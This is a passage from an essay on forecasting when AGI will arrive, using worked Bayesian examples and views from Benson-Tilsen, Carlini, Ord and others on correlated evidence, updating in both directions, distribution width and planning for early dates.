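She then sees what LLMs can do. She judges this three times as likely if no idea is missing as it would be if five were, and twice as likely if one is missing as if five were. She multiplies her three starting probabilities by 3, 2 and 1, then scales the results to add up to 100%. This gives 20% for no missing ideas, 40% for one and 40% for five. Her estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years rises to 47%.

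But perhaps the models' performance takes less general intelligence than she thought, which is Benson-Tilsen's missing update. A system that lacked several important ideas would then have been more likely to perform this well, so the evidence does less to distinguish the three cases. If the ratio weakens to 1.5 : 1.25 : 1, her probability of AGI within ten years rises only to 36%. She expects AGI sooner than before under either ratio, but her probability rises by 16 percentage points under the first and five under the second.

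The model leaves out a lot. It treats all ideas as equally hard to find, and it assumes that AGI arrives as soon as the last one is found. It is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter. Raising the 90% to 100% would add only one percentage point to the original forecast, while moving ten points of probability from five missing ideas to one would add seven.

### Counting the same evidence twice

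Suppose the forecaster now reads about two more benchmarks on which LLMs did surprisingly well, and each result is as strong as the first piece of evidence. If she treats all three as independent, she multiplies by the ratios three times, for a combined ratio of 27 : 8 : 1, and her probability of AGI within ten years becomes 73%. If the new benchmarks only measured the same ability again, her probability should have stayed at 47%.

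Most cases fall in between. If the errors in three equally good measurements have a correlation of 0.5, the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent measurements. Raising each ratio to the power 1.5 gives a 55% chance of AGI within ten years.

| Evidence from LLMs | No idea missing | One missing | Five missing | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 60% | 31% |
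| One result, weakened by the missing update | 13% | 33% | 53% | 36% |
| One result at full strength | 20% | 40% | 40% | 47% |
| Three results, correlation 0.5 | 26% | 43% | 30% | 55% |
| Three results treated as independent | 47% | 42% | 11% | 73% |

Benchmark results are probably highly correlated. Benson-Tilsen points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always short, easy to score and similar to one another, because a benchmark is hard to build otherwise. If these features make tasks easier for LLMs than for a person of similar understanding, they will inflate scores on nearly every benchmark at once. In FrontierMath, the October proofs and METR's original tasks, a program or a formal check can confirm the answers, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the three results as independent pieces of evidence.

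The sceptical evidence overlaps too. Patel can't get a model to work as his video editor, no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, and METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed. All three failures could come from one weakness, such as difficulty learning from vague feedback. If developers fixed that weakness, much of the case against short timelines might disappear at once.

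Arguments can be correlated in the same way. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* notes that people who expect AGI soon give many different reasons. This could mean that many separate considerations support short timelines. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that one underlying belief may produce all the reasons, that he may have talked to an unusual group, or that people may have reached their conclusion first and found the reasons later. A simple test is to ask someone what date they would expect if their favourite argument failed, since an unchanged date would show that their view didn't rest on that argument.

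### If language models make ideas arrive faster

Now suppose the forecaster decides that LLMs are not evidence of how many ideas are missing. Her probabilities for the three cases stay at 10%, 30% and 60%, but LLMs can still change how quickly people find the ideas.

| Average wait for an idea | If one is missing | If five are missing | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 57% | under 1% | 26% |
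| 8 years | 71% | 1% | 31% |
| about 6 years (30% faster) | 80% | 3% | 35% |
| 4 years (twice as fast) | 92% | 11% | 43% |

If LLMs double the pace, her chance of AGI within ten years rises to 43%, nearly as much as the full-strength evidence raised it. A 30% increase in pace has almost the same effect as the weakened evidence. Doubling the pace makes the largest proportional difference for someone who is certain that five ideas are missing, raising that person's chance from 1% to 11%. The median wait for the fifth idea falls from 37 years to 19.

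Benson-Tilsen considers a doubling about the most that is likely. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic doesn't show that a doubling has happened, because better scores on well-specified tasks aren't the same as new ideas about intelligence.

A comment under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that AI may not need to invent concepts, because even people rarely come up with powerful new ones, and those spread slowly. A system that very skilfully used the concepts already in books might therefore be able to improve itself. In the example, this would raise the probability that no idea is missing. Benson-Tilsen would ask how the commenter knows that the concepts in books are enough.

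The first row of the table shows the opposite effect. If LLMs draw people away from original research and stretch the average wait from eight years to 12, her chance of AGI within ten years falls to 26%. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview by Wiblin, suggests another way LLMs could lengthen the wait. Ord says that researchers who hand a four-hour task to an AI miss the understanding they would have gained by doing it themselves, and that many scientific breakthroughs depend on the mind working on a problem during sleep and breaks. Nobody has measured how large either effect is.

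### Saying beforehand what would count

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), Nicholas Carlini invited anyone who believes LLMs have a fundamental limit to name something that would prove them wrong. Carlini studies the security of machine learning systems and was about to join Anthropic. He had once been fairly sure that training a model to predict the next word couldn't produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. Models soon did far better, and he could no longer draw any clear line they wouldn't cross.

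He also described the signs he would expect in each of two futures. If progress was going to continue exponentially, someone should show within a year or two how to train a new generation of models on the outputs of the current one. If it was going to stall, developers should release more models like GPT-4.5, which he thought barely improved on GPT-4, and funding might dry up. The stall hasn't come, which is some evidence against a plateau. Training models on earlier models' outputs would be weaker evidence for exponential progress, because he wrote that reinforcement learning had already shown almost exactly this, so the test was nearly passed when he proposed it.

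*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, also from early 2025, gives a longer list of signs. It defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. According to the paper, if AGI were only a few years away, most of these signs should appear in 2025 and nearly all in 2026.

By late 2026, some of the signs on the list had appeared. Reasoning models had reached very high scores on FrontierMath, models could complete much longer software tasks, and at least one much larger model had brought a broad improvement. Other signs are weak or missing, including success on tasks without clear answers and at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably including continual learning. The page's slow scenario has also matched events poorly. In that scenario, problems that take people more than a few hours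 would be especially difficult for AI, but by November the estimated horizon on checkable tasks was about a working week.

A forecaster who had adopted this list would have good grounds to expect faster progress on checkable work, but weaker grounds to change their estimate of when AGI will arrive. Without the list, they could easily remember only the signs that appeared, or only the ones that didn't.

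Benson-Tilsen doubts that people should always have to name a precise test. He points out that people judge intent in criminal cases without being able to define it precisely, and are mostly right to rely on those judgements. This is a fair objection to ignoring anything that can't be measured. But unlike a juror, a forecaster who decides what a result meant after seeing it has a stake in the judgement.

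Benson-Tilsen accepted a precise test that a commenter proposed. The AI would have to solve more than 95% of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, starting from the axioms of set theory and without having seen any human mathematics. Benson-Tilsen said this "would be really crazy to see" and would probably mean that the AI could invent interesting concepts. He was much less sure what a score of just over 25% would mean, because some problems may need few new concepts. The test is useful because people disagree about whether an AI could pass it. The commenter thought that more than a fifth of the people on LessWrong who expected AGI within two or three years would consider success possible in 2025 if companies aimed for it.

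### Moving in both directions

A forecaster who would bring her forecast forward after a success has to push it back if the success doesn't come. In the worked example, suppose she had beforehand given the evidence a 60% chance of appearing if no idea was missing, 40% if one was and 20% if five were, the same 3 : 2 : 1 ratios as before. Her overall probability of seeing the evidence would have been 30%. Her chance of AGI within ten years would rise from 31% to 47% if the evidence appeared and fall to 24% if it didn't.

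The average of her estimates after the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome was, is 31%, where she started. The possible fall is smaller than the possible rise only because she thought a failure was more likely. Someone who moves their date earlier after every success but doesn't change it after any failure will end up with a forecast that is too early, even if they judge each success correctly.

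Failures are easy to overlook because they rarely have a date. GPT-5's score was published on a particular day, but nobody announces that models have gone another month without learning on the job. A forecaster can deal with this by setting deadlines. Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028. If it can't by then, he should expect other office work to take longer too, unless he can point to some special difficulty with taxes.

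An old model's failure may be weak evidence about what the next one can do. Carlini complains about people who find one silly mistake and treat it as proof that a model is useless, and he guessed with about 70% confidence that LLMs would soon solve any set of simple tasks a sceptic could propose. A failure is stronger evidence when several generations of models repeat it despite serious efforts to fix it.

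### A missing objection isn't proof

Being unable to name anything that would stop LLMs from becoming AGI is only weak evidence that nothing will, though people sometimes draw that conclusion. People usually can't describe an idea before somebody has it. In the example, if one or five ideas are missing, there might still be an 80% chance that nobody can name one, compared with 100% if none is missing. Seeing that nobody can name a missing idea would therefore raise the chance of AGI within ten years only from 31% to 32%.

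The lack of proof that researchers already have all the important ideas doesn't mean that some must be missing. Benson-Tilsen compared AGI to a bridge, which a pile of steel won't form by accident. Demski replied that a bridge becomes much more likely when people are trying to build one, and asked whether the same argument would have shown that bridges were a long way off. Companies spend enormous sums looking for arrangements of their networks that work, so the comparison is little help in estimating how many more attempts researchers need.

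Carlini thinks that anyone who claims a machine will be able to do everything people can should show how, and that anyone who claims a long, steady trend is about to stop should explain why. Physics explains why taller towers and better hot-air balloons would never have reached the Moon, but nobody has found a comparable law for LLMs. Carlini still expected some obstacle to stop their exponential growth, though he had "no earthly idea" what it would be.

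Ord describes the related mistake of treating the current benchmark as the last one. His example is the history of mathematics. Until the 20th century, mathematicians spent roughly half their time on numerical calculation. Machines took that over, and software later took over much of the algebra, but mathematicians still had plenty to do. If AI takes over proofs, harder work may again remain, such as choosing questions and founding new fields. AI may learn to do that too, but its success at proofs doesn't show how many layers of harder work are left.

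### How wide the distribution should be

Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. In his essay for Forethought, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

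He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. A forecaster who gives a narrow range has to assume that equally capable people who disagree are almost never closer to the truth. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two of its researchers work with much the same data, yet one expects important milestones to take two or three times as long as the other does. Demski says his median has been decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen, and only a few years away after talking to Kokotajlo. If one good conversation can move a forecast that far, the forecaster should spread their probability over both answers.

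Benson-Tilsen objected mainly to Demski's confidence. When Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60%, Benson-Tilsen told him he would still disagree with an estimate of 15% but wouldn't find it especially strange.

Ord's other reason is that even forecasters known for short timelines, such as Kokotajlo, allow for late dates. For some definitions of AGI, Ord would add more time. He compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but couldn't yet run Apple. He guesses that reaching senior-level competence might take six months to 20 years, depending on the job, because some experience takes calendar time to gain.

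Carlini argues for wide margins of error. In 2025, he thought LLMs might surpass experts at most or all economically useful mental work within three to five years, or might only become cheaper and somewhat better. He called both possible but expected something in between. He uses NASA to show how a trend can end. Its share of the American federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within five years and never recovered. Someone extrapolating from the 1960s might have expected people on Mars.

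Another reason for a broad distribution is that nobody knows how fast ideas arrive. The worked example assumed one every eight years on average. Suppose instead that the average wait is equally likely to be four years or 16. If five ideas are missing, the chance of having them all within ten years rises from 1% to 5%, and the chance of still waiting after 50 years rises from 25% to 40%. Uncertainty about the rate makes both early and late dates more likely, so it shouldn't be used only as an argument for late ones.

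A forecast can also be too wide. An interval from three years to 100 is hard to prove wrong, and a forecaster could keep it whatever happened. Expert disagreement shows that the distribution should be wide, but not where its centre should be. Strong evidence should narrow it, and if AI research becomes self-sustaining, forecasters should put much more probability on the next few years. Whether a range is reasonable depends on whether the forecaster can say what would change it.

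### Believing one thing and planning for another

Many people forecast AGI so that they can prepare for it, and the most likely date isn't always the one to prepare for. If AGI arrives soon, society will be less ready, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and today's plans will fit the circumstances better. Work that would help in that case may therefore do more good than the probability of early arrival alone suggests.

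Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. They also think an hour of work aimed at that case would do three times as much good, if it happened, as an hour aimed at later dates would do if AGI came later. Multiplying each probability by the relative value of the work gives 0.6 (0.2 × 3) for the early case and 0.8 (0.8 × 1) for the later one. As a rough guide, about 43% of the effort (0.6 out of 1.4) could then go to the early case. Their forecast for AGI within five years is still 20%, because the 43% also reflects how useful the work would be.

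Ord accepts these advantages of preparing for AGI to arrive early, and he thinks governments give the possibility far too little attention. But he rejects the advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. If a five-year project has a 20% chance of coming too late, it loses 20% of its expected value, which hardly matters if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one. With that tenfold difference, the quick project would be better only if AGI had more than a 90% chance of arriving before the long one was finished. People may still avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AGI arrived halfway through, but Ord points out that such an outcome wouldn't make the decision wrong.

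He recommends that different people prepare for different dates. A town near a volcano needs an evacuation plan in case of an eruption this year, and it should also start earthworks that would take ten years to build, but the same person doesn't have to do both. Ministers make a mistake if they treat experts' uncertainty about the date as permission to choose whichever one suits them.

Benson-Tilsen worries about what happens when everyone plans around the same belief, even a correct one. Suppose funders agree that AGI will probably arrive within ten years, and each pays for the few projects that look best on that assumption. As *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* explains, projects that would help only after 30 years then get nothing, although a sensible overall plan would include some of them. People also stop proposing such projects because they don't expect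 funding. To avoid this, each funder would have to consider what the others had left out as well as the forecast.

Other people think the dates get too much attention. In the discussion under *Enough about AI timelines*, one writer argues that dates create panic and lead people to quibble over the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger. This objection is reasonable when the same action makes sense for any plausible date. But a person choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one has to consider the date, as does a government choosing between quick precautions and ones that take years.
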